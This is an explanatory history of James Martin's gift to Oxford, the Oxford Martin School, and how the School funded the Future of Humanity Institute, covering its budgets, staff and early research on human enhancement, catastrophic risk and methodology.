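# James Martin's gift to Oxford and the Oxford Martin School's funding of the Future of Humanity Institute

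## James Martin, the 2005 endowment and the School it created

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British computing author, lecturer and businessman. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford an endowment, usually put at $100 million, to found the James Martin 21st Century School ("the School"), an interdisciplinary research centre. It has been called the Oxford Martin School since 2010.

The School funded research groups including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers studied humanity's future, including catastrophes that could end the species and technologies that could alter human nature.

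### Martin's career and his view of the century

Martin grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, Leicestershire, and won a scholarship to Keble College, Oxford, where he studied physics. He joined IBM in 1959. According to *James Martin obituary* (Campbell-Kelly, 2013), the company sent him to New York to work on Sabre, an airline reservations project that became the first commercial real-time computer system, meaning one that processes business information as it comes in. He later moved to IBM's in-house university, where he taught himself to lecture although he was very shy, and began writing textbooks, including more than 60 for a single publisher over two decades.

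General readers knew him for *The Wired Society*, which was published in 1977 or 1978 (accounts differ) and nominated for a Pulitzer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013), it described a world of networked personal computers, with telecommuting and electronic commerce. Not all of his predictions came true. For example, another of his books, from 1977, had fashionable young women wearing wristwatches made in orbit.

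He made his fortune lecturing to executives on these subjects. During a year's leave from IBM in 1977, he toured the world speaking about the coming computer revolution and made a million dollars, so he left the company to continue lecturing. Hundreds of managers at a time paid several thousand dollars each for his five-day seminars. Martin told the interviewer for The Independent's *The $100 man* (2011) that the seminars led people to buy his books, and the books led them to buy his videos, while software licences brought in comparatively little. In 1981 he also founded James Martin Associates, a London consultancy that grew into the international firm Headstrong.

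Campbell-Kelly dates Martin's worry about the future of humankind to around 1990. Martin himself liked to date his change of direction to the morning after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he was due to address several thousand executives in Hong Kong. He had spent the night rewriting his talk around the attacks, but the only question he could get from the audience was about a new IBM operating system. Both accounts can be right if the lecture led Martin to plan how to act on a worry he already had.

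He set out his thinking in *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (2006). Its central image, which Le Pla quotes at length in *Bookcase*, is of humanity on rafts, heading towards a bottleneck in the middle of a river canyon as the water speeds up. The pressures that meet in the bottleneck include population growth, shortages of food and water, climate change and technology that advances faster than people can manage it. In the extracts from the first chapter in *21st Century Thinking* (2016), Martin calls this the first century since the caveman era in which *Homo sapiens* could come to an end. He also looks there for "leverage factors", cheap and politically achievable steps with large effects. His example is teaching women in poor countries to read, after which they tend to have fewer children.

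Santamaria's interview with Martin, *The Time Is Now*, summarises his argument that people can "make it or break it" this century, depending on how well they prepare. Martin leaned towards "make", and stressed to the Oxford physiologist Denis Noble in Voices from Oxford's *Dr James Martin* that humanity would survive the century. He thought the open choice was between disasters that nearly wiped humanity out and a new era of civilisation. Le Pla counts 15 challenges in the book, from extreme poverty and terrorism to the enhancement of the human body. FHI's subjects were therefore on Martin's list from the start, along with many others.

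### The 2004 institute and the 2005 endowment

Martin's money reached Oxford in stages. According to Times Higher Education's *Student largesse* (2004), he promised £670,000 a year in March 2004 for a new Institute for Science and Civilisation, and the sum could pass £1 million a year in 20 years. That is growth of about 2% a year, so it may have been little more than an allowance for inflation. The institute opened inside Oxford's Saïd Business School. A visitor from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a Californian forecasting group, attributed the unusual location partly to Martin being an entrepreneur (IFTF, *Visit to the James Martin Institute*).

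The much larger gift followed at the start of June 2005. Garner (2005), in *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, traces the idea to a meeting three years earlier in Bermuda, where Martin lived, between him and John Hood, before Hood became Oxford's vice-chancellor. Martin had also talked to Harvard, Yale and Stanford. He thought an American university would turn the project into engineering and play down philosophy and the effects on society. Oxford, he told Santamaria, had more philosophers than any other university. His preference for a university strong in philosophy suited a group like FHI, which belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy.

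An endowment is a gift that the recipient invests, spending the income each year and keeping the capital. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* reports a gift of £60 million, expected to provide about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity, or 5% of the capital. To sustain that payout without the capital losing buying power, the investments have to earn 5% above inflation every year, so the £3 million was planned but could not be guaranteed.

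### A small hub with changeable spokes

*New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, from the European Union's research news service CORDIS, describes the School as a hub with "changeable spokes". The hub consisted of a director, a small administrative staff and around ten James Martin Fellows from inside and outside the university, but the School had no conventional faculty of its own. The spokes were research institutes, each with its own subject. Early examples were an institute for the future of the mind under the pharmacologist Susan Greenfield, the Oxford Institute of Ageing under Sarah Harper, and the Environmental Change Institute under Diana Liverman.

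Almost all the spokes were funded for three years at a time, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives. The institute founded in 2004 was exempt from the three-year term because its job was to bring together the work of the others. Because most commitments of the permanent endowment's income were temporary, the School could drop one subject and take up another. Years later, the Oxford Martin School's *Ideas into action* described the School as a "kickstarter" for experimental research and reported that many of its first programmes had become independently funded institutes.

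The income was modest once the School had divided it among its institutes. By December 2008, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* podcast page carried showcase talks from twelve institutes, including FHI. An equal split of £3 million a year would have given each institute £250,000, before deducting the cost of the School's own staff. The actual shares may not have been equal, but this estimate gives a better sense of what an institute could expect than the headline figure does.

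*Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) quotes an Oxford press officer describing the School as "a virtual school in a way." Ian Goldin, the founding director, recalled on the Oxford Martin School website in 2016 that one of his first tasks was to find a temporary office. The School moved into part of the Old Indian Institute on Broad Street in 2007 and took over the whole building in 2013, according to the School's *History of the Old Indian Institute building*. Its researchers mostly stayed in their departments across the university. A group could be administered in one place and get a large part of its budget from another.

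### The matched pledge of 2009

On 12 March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin offered the School up to $50 million more. This time he would only match what other donors gave. According to edie, an environmental news site, each outside gift had to be at least $1 million and arrive before 12 March 2010. When Garner (2009) covered the launch in *Tycoon gives Oxford £36m to tackle threat of climate change*, the School already had the first gift, £800,000 for research on inner-city life.

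Newman reported in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (April 2010) that about 30 donors, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, had met the target within the year. The condition seems to have motivated at least some of them. Beecroft, who supported a computing project, told the student newspaper Cherwell that Martin's pledge gave him and the other donors the incentive to raise the $1 million they needed to qualify (*$100 million for Oxford research*). The School received more than 35 applications for matched money from within the university and chose 19 projects, on subjects from vaccine design and tidal power to the future of cities. Goldin announced the choice in the School's *Introducing the new size and shape of the James Martin 21st Century School* (2010).

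Martin's $50 million and the donors' $50 million add up to $100 million, the same amount as the 2005 gift. This coincidence has caused confusion. Newman (2010), in *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, gives $100 million for the founding endowment and, a few paragraphs later, writes of the "resulting $100 million endowment fund" that would pay for the 19 projects. Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gives $100 million (£66 million) for both. The other donors matched Martin's 2009 pledge, though a hurried reader could easily conclude that they had matched the original gift. The Oxford Martin School's announcement placed the 2009 pledge "on top of" the 2005 endowment, and no report from 2005 mentions a matching condition.

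### How large the gifts were

Writers have put the 2005 gift at £60 million, £65 million, £66 million, £71 million and £100 million. Most of the variation comes from exchange rates. Several writers gave a sum in both pounds and dollars, so the rate they used can be calculated and applied to $100 million.

| Published | Source | Conversion printed | Dollars per pound | $100m at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
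| August 2005 | Guinnessy | $100m = £60m | 1.67 | £60m |
| March 2009 | Garner | $50m = £36m | 1.39 | £72m |
| March 2009 | edie | $100m = £71m | 1.41 | £71m |
| April 2010 | Newman | $50m = £32.6m | 1.53 | £65m |
| May 2010 | Newman | $100m = £66m | 1.52 | £66m |

The figures above £70 million date from the spring of 2009, when the pound was weak, and those of £65 million or £66 million fit the exchange rate a year later, so none of them is evidence that the gift itself had grown. The two figures from 2005 don't match exactly. A pound bought about $1.80 that June, which would make £60 million about $108 million, so at least one of the two is rounded. The £60 million figure is more useful for understanding what the School could spend, because it corresponds to the £3 million of yearly income.

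In 2009, Garner put the first gift at £100 million, a figure that no exchange rate explains. The article is full of dollar sums, so by far the most likely explanation is that a pound sign replaced a dollar sign by mistake. Some sources also give the wrong date. Williamson (2013), in *Dr James Martin*, and MoneyWeek both date the gift to 2004, perhaps confusing it with the institute Martin promised that year, but newspapers reported the gift as news in June 2005.

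Sources also disagree about Martin's total giving. Campbell-Kelly's obituary gives $150 million, which is the endowment plus the matched pledge, and the Los Angeles Times gives "more than" that amount. Williamson's sterling figures, £60 million and a later £30 million, add up to £90 million. At the April 2010 exchange rate, $150 million is about £98 million. Cherwell's *Oxford University's largest private donor found dead* reports that his gifts "greatly exceed" £100 million. At the March 2009 rate, when the pound was weak, $150 million would be £108 million, and the 2004 promise might add about £13 million, the capital needed to pay £670,000 a year at a 5% payout. Neither adjustment is large enough to explain "greatly", and Cherwell gives no breakdown, so $150 million is the better-supported total.

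### The new name

The matched pledge also led to the change of name. The School explained in its winter *Newsletter* (2010) that the success of the challenge had given it an opportunity to reorganise its research and "refresh our overall identity". It wanted the public to connect it more closely with Oxford University, and it wanted to position itself as the world's leading source of thinking about the century's problems. It introduced "Oxford Martin School", which it called its new short name, over the summer of 2010. The formal launch took place at the Royal Society in London on 27 September, before an audience of more than 200, according to the School's event page.

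When the School took the name, it also reorganised its research into four clusters: health and medicine, energy and environment, technology and society, and ethics and governance. It now had thirty institutes and programmes. FHI belonged to the ethics and governance cluster, alongside groups working on the laws of war and the ethics of biotechnology.

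## How the School's money reached FHI, and how much it was

FHI was one of the first groups the School funded, and Bostrom had asked the university for the money himself.

### Bostrom's approach to the university

Bostrom had joined Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. He wrote about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He was also a transhumanist, part of a loose movement of people who want to use technology to radically extend human abilities and lifespans.

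According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025), Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Savulescu was another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise people's capacities above normal. Bostrom then went to the university's development office, which deals with donors, and argued that his subjects belonged in Martin's plan.

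FHI's staff also passed down a story about a dinner. Oxford liked to seat donors beside interesting academics, and at one such dinner Bostrom supposedly talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism until Martin was, as one early colleague put it, "blown away". *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine version of Ough's chapter, calls this "FHI lore". In the book, Ough adds that Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when. Martin is dead, so only a second-hand anecdote remains. Bostrom also stressed to Ough that there was no single turning point. The dinner may well have happened and helped, but the anecdote is weak evidence for why FHI got its grant. The approach to the development office is better attested, though it also rests on memories about twenty years old.

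The two men had other links. Bostrom appeared in a documentary that Martin made, and Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a fellowship for 2005–2006 at Martin's earlier Institute for Science and Civilisation. It gives only the years, so the fellowship could have come before or after the decision to fund FHI.

### Who founded FHI, and when

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates FHI's founding to June 2005, the month of Martin's gift. FHI's earliest web page described it as "newly established" and part of the School, with Bostrom as director and job advertisements still to come. The page probably dates from before July 2005, when Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who became one of FHI's earliest researchers, came to Oxford for his interview. FHI's first budget year began that November, and Sandberg started work in January 2006.

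Bostrom founded, named and directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Martin gave the endowment to the university, and the School passed some of the money on to the institute. The Lifeboat Foundation (2007), an American nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, wrongly announced that Martin had founded the institute when it gave him an award in October 2007 for the achievements of "his Future of Humanity Institute".

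The mistake is easy to understand, because Martin did more for FHI than endow the School that funded it. Sandberg (2024) recalls in FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that Martin spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research.

### What each funder paid

Sandberg also gives the fullest account of FHI's early income, in a footnote. He was at FHI almost from the start, but he describes his report as a kind of oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete. Most of the sums he gives are round numbers.

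The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology ("the FutureTech programme"), named in the footnote, was another School programme, which Bostrom directed alongside FHI. Amlin, also named there, was a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers.

| Source of the money | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The School: first grant and its extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| The School: FutureTech programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
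| A private donor, as a supplement to the FutureTech money | £225,000 | not given separately |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| A small number of private individuals | £760,000 | before 2016 |

Amlin paid for research on a problem in the insurance industry. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models to estimate catastrophe losses, so a flaw in one model could hurt many companies at once. As far as Sandberg knows, this was Oxford philosophy's first collaboration with industry. The project produced a scoring system for systemic risk, and he thought it was useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI.

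Sandberg writes that 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts he gives roughly match these shares, though he doesn't make clear whether the £760,000 from individuals includes the £225,000. If it does, the total is £4.16 million, of which the School's £2.5 million is 60%, Amlin's money 22% and the donors' 18%. If it doesn't, the total is £4.385 million and the shares are 57%, 21% and 22%. Both sets round to 60/20/20 at the nearest ten, but the first is closer to Sandberg's figure for the School.

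The 60% depends much more on counting the FutureTech programme as part of FHI. If only the School's £1.3 million in direct grants to FHI counts, its share of the £4.16 million falls to 31%. There are good reasons to count the programme too. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014), whose interviewer worked at FHI, treats the programme and FHI as one organisation because they had the same director and offices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed both, told the interviewer that a single project was paying for Bostrom's salary and FHI's conferences, visitors and website, and that it would end in August 2015. This was almost certainly the FutureTech programme, since the School's grant for it ended that year.

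Sandberg's split is also incomplete because it lists no European Union money, although he describes the EU-funded ENHANCE project of 2006–2008 as FHI's first major project. FHI worked on ENHANCE with another Oxford centre, so its part of the money may have been small. The School's share would fall below half only if the omitted income added more than £840,000 to the £4.16 million total, or more than £615,000 to the larger total. The research grants that FHI won in 2015 were larger than either amount, but they came so late in the period that FHI must have spent most of the money afterwards. The School was very probably the largest funder of FHI's first decade, even if 60% is a little too high.

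### The first grant beside the School's income

FHI's £1.3 million in direct grants averages about £186,000 a year over the seven calendar years from 2006 to 2012, or £217,000 if the money covered only six years. When the School opened, it expected £3 million a year from its endowment, so FHI's grants averaged 6% or 7% of that starting income. Both averages are below the £250,000 a year that each of twelve institutes would have received from an equal split.

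The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. The £3 million comes from the 2005 plan, so 6% or 7% is not FHI's share of what the School actually spent. The average also doesn't show the size of the grant Bostrom won in 2005, because Sandberg counts that grant together with its extensions. The original grant ran for three years, like most of the School's early grants, and Ough describes it only as enough for a few people.

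FHI's own reports show that it budgeted £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the year after. Readers who wanted to know where to donate quoted these figures in the comments on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Sotala, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong that compared FHI's output with that of an American institute. One reader was puzzled that FHI had spent only £135,815 in the second year. The most likely explanation is that the report with these figures came out in July 2007, about four months before the budget year ended.

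For the year to September 2009, FHI reported that about half its budget came from the School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists". It listed the donations:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest individual donor | £161,308 |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 |
| Second individual donor | £13,435 |
| Third individual donor | £9,392 |
| Smaller gifts together | £780 |
| Total | £230,987 |

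If the School matched this total, it paid around £231,000 that year and the whole budget was about £462,000. This is an estimate, because "about half" is imprecise and FHI may not have spent every gift in the year it arrived. The School's estimated share is still close to the average of £186,000 to £217,000 from Sandberg's footnote, written fifteen years later. Most of the money from "philanthropists" came from one person, who gave 70% of the listed total.

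### How many people the money supported

According to Sandberg, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. Timelines Wiki lists four who joined in 2006: Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel. Perhaps the EU project paid for one of them, or some worked part-time.

The School's grant could pay for Bostrom and about three research fellows. One reader of FHI's budget tables estimated that a fellow cost around £45,000 a year and Bostrom around £50,000. At those rates, Bostrom and three fellows would have cost £185,000 a year, leaving almost nothing from the £186,000 average for travel, workshops or rent. FHI also had research associates, such as the economist Robin Hanson, but it paid them no salary.

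The number later fell. Sotala quotes FHI's report for 2008–2010, which described the institute as understaffed because Roache was on maternity leave, a new fellow had been in post for only two months, and Bostrom and Sandberg had been the only research staff for half of the two years. Over 170 people had applied for the new fellow's post. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that FHI advertised another position in late 2012 and found four people it wanted, but had the money for only one.

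By April 2014, with the FutureTech programme and Amlin both funding it, FHI had a budget of about £700,000 and a staff of twelve, nine of them researchers.

### When the School's money stopped

The Oxford Martin School has published two different end dates for its funding of FHI. Its page *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of its direct funding, as does Sandberg's footnote. Its news item *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015 as the end of its funding. Both dates make sense if the later one includes the FutureTech programme.

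The programme's dates are harder to reconcile. Sandberg writes that FHI secured the grant in 2011 and received the money between 2012 and 2014, and Bostrom writes that he directed the programme from 2011 to 2014. But the Oxford Martin School's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* lists the grant as running from 2011 to 2015.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's figures from 2014 favour the School's dates. He told Beckstead that two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, supplied more than 80% of FHI's budget. The second must be Amlin's, which provided £0.9 million over roughly three years, or £300,000 a year. If the School spread its £1.2 million over four years from September 2011, the start date given by Timelines Wiki, it also provided £300,000 a year, and the two projects together supplied 86% of the £700,000 budget. Over three years, the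 School's money would come to £400,000 a year, and the two projects would account for the entire budget. But FHI was also receiving private gifts, including a large donation from Alexander Tamas that paid for one researcher's fellowship. The figures are too round to be conclusive, but they fit a four-year grant better than a three-year one.

### The School, the Faculty and the offices

On a website about global catastrophic risks, FHI described itself as part of both the Faculty of Philosophy and the School.

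The School gave FHI money and connected it to a network of other institutes. Sandberg writes that FHI's job in this network was to look ahead for long-term, overarching problems, while the other institutes worked on more specific ones. Goldin wanted the School's researchers to be able to answer the "so what?" question by explaining how their work could change anything in the world. If they could, the School was willing to support their outreach to policymakers.

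The Faculty handled the administration. Its staff interviewed Sandberg in 2005, although the post was at a new institute with outside money and he was not a philosopher. Grants also had to pass through the Faculty before FHI could spend them. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI's closing statement called the Faculty its "organizational home", and from 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring. The School's support could therefore pay for a post at FHI without ensuring that FHI could fill it.

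FHI's offices were in Littlegate House, a building on St Ebbe's Street full of small university centres. For the first years it shared rooms there with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, and Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside the Centre". Around 2011 it moved downstairs to a larger set of rooms. The central room, which had whiteboards on most of its walls, became the main place for group discussion. FHI named it the James Martin Room and hung a picture of Martin there after his death in 2013. FHI stayed in Littlegate House until 2021.

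By 2014, FHI was paying for this space out of its own budget. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the basic cost of a researcher at about £55,000 a year, including office rent and an £8,000 charge for the university's infrastructure. For nine researchers, the charge alone would come to £72,000, or about a tenth of the budget, so some of the money the School gave FHI went back to the university. It is less clear who paid the rent in 2006, when FHI was a handful of people in shared rooms.

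## What FHI studied in its first years, and what the funding had to do with it

Bostrom announced what FHI would study before he hired any researchers. The institute's first web page, from 2005, lists four research programmes. The list had changed slightly by September 2009, when FHI advertised the research post described in Moral Machines' *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009).

| Programme in 2005 | Some of its questions | Work area in 2009 |
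|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | What most threatens human survival, how likely is it, and are there cost-effective ways to reduce the risk? | Global catastrophic risks |
| Maximizing human potential | How can science and medicine improve thinking, mood and healthy lifespan? | Ethical issues related to human enhancement |
| Ethics and public perception of human enhancement | Why do people judge enhancement as they do, and are they right? | Ethical issues related to human enhancement |
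| Impacts of future technologies and human transformation | How would molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence affect the future? | Impacts of future technologies |
| None | What tools do researchers need to study such risks? (a question within the risk programme) | Probabilistic methodology, applied epistemology and rationality |

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Applied epistemology is the study of how people can form more accurate beliefs in practice.

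Half of FHI's original programmes were about enhancement, but by 2009 enhancement was one of four work areas. Research methods had grown from a few scattered questions into a subject in their own right. Sandberg remembers three main interests that took shape gradually: enhancement and other technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and how to think well about such uncertain subjects. Bostrom seems to have had this division in mind early on. According to Timelines Wiki, he named almost the same three "work streams" in his speech at FHI's welcome event.

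### Interests older than the gift

The 2005 programmes closely follow Bostrom's earlier work. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and in 2002 had published a paper classifying existential risks. A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that ensuring humanity's survival matters more than speeding up technology, because the future could contain so many lives. The web page also mentions his simulation argument, that people may be living in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. He was the only person named on the page, so he almost certainly drew up the programmes himself.

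The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* supports this. It describes applying several disciplines to Bostrom's existential-risk research as one of FHI's founding aims. But the university wrote the document years later to show assessors that the research had been influential, and the document wrongly dates the FutureTech programme to 2005. The publications from before Martin's gift are better evidence.

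Martin's influence on the choice of subjects is harder to find. Sandberg praises Martin's support for FHI but doesn't credit him with proposing a project. On the first web page, Bostrom promised to look for "high-leverage points" where a moderate investment could bring enormous benefits. The phrase resembles Martin's idea of "leverage factors", and Bostrom may have taken the idea from Martin or worded it to appeal to him, but the phrase is common among people who think about how to spend money well. Other subjects on Martin's list, such as extreme poverty and shortages of food and water, never became FHI programmes.

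The School's part in setting the agenda is also uncertain. Sandberg describes FHI's task of looking ahead for long-term issues, but he doesn't say who thought of it. Bostrom was already promising to study "big picture issues for humanity" when the School was weeks old, and Goldin did not become its director until 2006. The School probably gave an official role to work that Bostrom had proposed to do anyway.

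### Enhancement, and a neighbour with the same interests

Besides FHI, the School paid another group to think about enhancement, the Programme on the Ethics of the New Biosciences (BEP). Savulescu, who had told Bostrom about Martin's plans, directed BEP, which studied stem cell science, cloning, artificial reproduction and the new genetics. In its first newsletter, from June 2006, BEP introduced four new researchers, thanked Martin for his generosity and called FHI its "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty".

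The two groups ran a weekly seminar on Tuesday afternoons, where graduate students and visiting professors tried out new work. That summer's topics included the moral status of the embryo and cognitive enhancement (improving abilities such as memory and attention). The seminar was in its third term, so it had probably started in the autumn of 2005, before FHI had any full-time staff besides Bostrom. The two groups also planned a joint launch conference for October 2006.

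Their main joint product was a book of essays edited by Savulescu and Bostrom. BEP reported that the seminar discussions had helped shape it, and expected Oxford University Press to publish it in 2007 as *Enhancement of Human Beings*. It came out in January 2009 as *Human Enhancement*. The contributors discussed whether people should modify human nature and whether athletes should be allowed to use drugs.

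European funding also led FHI towards research on enhancement. The ENHANCE project studied the ethics and social effects of enhancement, and FHI and the Uehiro Centre, which Savulescu also directed, took on the part about cognition. Sandberg built the project's website in March 2006 and helped organise its workshops on cognition in May 2006 and March 2007. A separate workshop in May 2006 covered enhancement in sport.

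In July 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published one of FHI's best-known papers on the subject, *The Reversal Test*. They wanted to find out when people oppose a change only because they prefer things as they are. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be good to lower it. If the person says no, they seem to believe that intelligence is already at the best possible level, and they owe an explanation of why. Without one, it is reasonable to suspect bias. The test does not prove that enhancement is good, because there may be an explanation, such as the risks or costs of making the change.

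Ough writes that FHI's agenda in these years was primarily about the ethics of enhancement. Bostrom had built two of his four programmes around this subject before ENHANCE began, so the EU can't have given it to FHI. The grant did commit FHI to one branch of the subject, cognitive enhancement, and to a list of "deliverables", the reports and events that a funder expects in return. Sandberg says that FHI tried to produce these while protecting time for the questions its researchers cared about more. Without the grant, FHI would probably have done less on cognition, but nobody can say how much less.

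FHI began to wind down the cognitive work around 2010 because, according to Sandberg, enhancement looked likely to matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The end of the EU project two years earlier must also have made that work easier to give up.

### Catastrophic risks and the School's interest in policy

FHI's largest public event of the period was a conference on global catastrophic risks, held at the Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) page, it brought together scholars from many disciplines to discuss problems and methods their subjects shared. The topics included artificial intelligence, nuclear terrorism, pandemics, comets and exploding stars. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* programme lists lectures by Robin Hanson on social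 collapse, by FHI associate Peter Taylor on insurance, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, on thinking rationally about the end of the world.

The conference coincided with the launch of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Twenty-six experts contributed. Most chapters covered particular dangers, such as nuclear war, biological weapons, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. Others covered problems common to all of them, including how to predict disasters and what governments could do. Sandberg counts the book and the conference among FHI's key achievements of the period because they helped bring separate specialists together into a field.

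The astronomer Martin Rees, who was on the School's advisory council by early 2009, wrote the foreword. The School may have helped to bring him in, but he would have been an obvious choice anyway, because he had published a book in 2003 about humanity's chances of surviving the century.

The School's interest in policy is easiest to see on the day after the conference. On 21 July many of the participants moved to the School for a workshop with policymakers, which FHI ran jointly with the Policy Foresight Programme, part of the institute that Martin had funded in 2004. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, took the chair. Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the recommendations to the British government, which included:

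- Fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years.
- Do more international work to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium.
- Plan for several catastrophes happening at once, and for the breakdown of civil order.
- Promote an international process to assess new biotechnologies that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.
- Use better forecasting methods, and watch for institutional agendas and cognitive biases that could skew the results.

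Bostrom told the workshop that larger stocks of food and supplies would protect a society against many kinds of disaster. He also warned that a government's overreaction to a terrorist attack could kill at least ten times as many people as the attack. Hanson compared social collapse to falling downstairs, where the danger comes less from the first missed step than from the steps that follow.

This was the kind of answer to "so what?" that Goldin wanted, and the School supplied the building and one of the partners. FHI would probably have held a conference without the School, but it might not have added a day with policymakers. The workshop's record is no evidence that the government acted on the advice.

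FHI was less active in policy than some of the School's other groups. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Spring newsletter* (2009) lists three policy briefings, on ageing, migration and the international duty to protect civilians. The one on ageing came from Savulescu's programme, and none came from FHI. The newsletter mentions FHI for its book on enhancement, its new website and its blog.

By the end of 2010, Bostrom had advised outside bodies including the US State Department's Global Futures Forum, the defence company BAE Systems and a World Economic Forum council on catastrophic risks. The School had presented its research at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2009, so its contacts may have helped bring about his invitation to advise the council. The University of Oxford attributes all the invitations to Bostrom's research.

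### Methods and brain emulation

FHI worked on methods because researchers cannot estimate the risk of human extinction by counting how often it happens, and the other ways of estimating it can go wrong.

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined one way this happens. If a large enough asteroid had hit Earth in the recent geological past, humans would not be here to find the crater. Scientists can therefore only study a planet that has escaped such disasters, and if they assume its history is typical, they will underestimate the danger. The paper called the part of the record that observers cannot see the "anthropic shadow".

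Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand also studied the chance that a risk calculation is itself mistaken. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet, and that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error. An error is then a million times more likely than the disaster they calculated. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, though this does not make the accelerator dangerous. The three researchers applied this reasoning to real safety assessments of accelerators and, according to Sandberg, found them somewhat flawed.

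FHI also took the subject to a wider audience by supporting Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future. Hanson, Bostrom and others started the blog in November 2006. In 2009 the James Martin 21st Century School advertised a "sister" site, Less Wrong, and said it had been set up because of increasing demand.

The most speculative project was on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer in enough detail to reproduce the mind. FHI held a two-day workshop on it in May 2007. The following year Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a "roadmap" of the scientific and technical advances it would take. Sandberg's long-standing interest in the subject probably best explains the project. FHI published the roadmap as its own technical report, so Sandberg and Bostrom did not need to persuade a journal that the topic was respectable.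 Even in its leanest years, FHI evidently had some freedom to follow its researchers' interests.

### The effect of having little money

FHI produced a great deal for a handful of paid researchers. From November 2005 to July 2007 it counted 40 journal papers, or about two a month, along with 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. It also had 32 more papers in preparation and 20 reprints and translations. Unpaid associates may have written some of the journal papers, and some must have been under way before FHI opened, because journals take so long to publish.

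Sandberg attributes part of this output to the pressure researchers felt to write "academically legible" papers, ones that other academics would recognise as proper work in an existing discipline. They sometimes took up less relevant topics to pay the bills. The same concern affected hiring, because outside members of the Faculty sat on the appointment panels and had to understand what a candidate did.

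Bostrom made a similar complaint on LessWrong in June 2011, after readers had questioned how much of FHI's research was relevant to the dangers they cared about. He blamed much of the "dispersion" of FHI's work on a lack of unrestricted money and guaranteed future funding. Without enough private donations, he wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced FHI into less important work. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors then held that work against FHI. Sandberg quotes the comment in a footnote without naming its author, but Sotala identifies Bostrom in the discussion under *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*.

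He was writing for potential donors, so he had a reason to stress the lack of money. His explanation fits the period of ENHANCE better than 2008–09, when the School and private donors supplied nearly all of FHI's budget and little of it can have come from academic grants. The point about guarantees applies more widely, including to the School, whose support came for a few years at a time. The post that FHI advertised in 2009 lasted only two years.

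More money would not have solved the whole problem. In the same discussion, Bostrom described a choice between weaker candidates who already worked on FHI's subjects and slightly stronger ones who might go on to do irrelevant research. The post in the Moral Machines advertisement left room for this, since the new fellow was to develop an independent programme of research as well as assist Bostrom and carry out duties for the Faculty. One reader of *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* complained about the papers of Eric Mandelbaum, who joined FHI as a postdoctoral fellow in 2010. The papers the reader objected to were respectable philosophy but had little to do with the survival of humanity. Their subjects included John Locke's answer to a puzzle about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise shapes.

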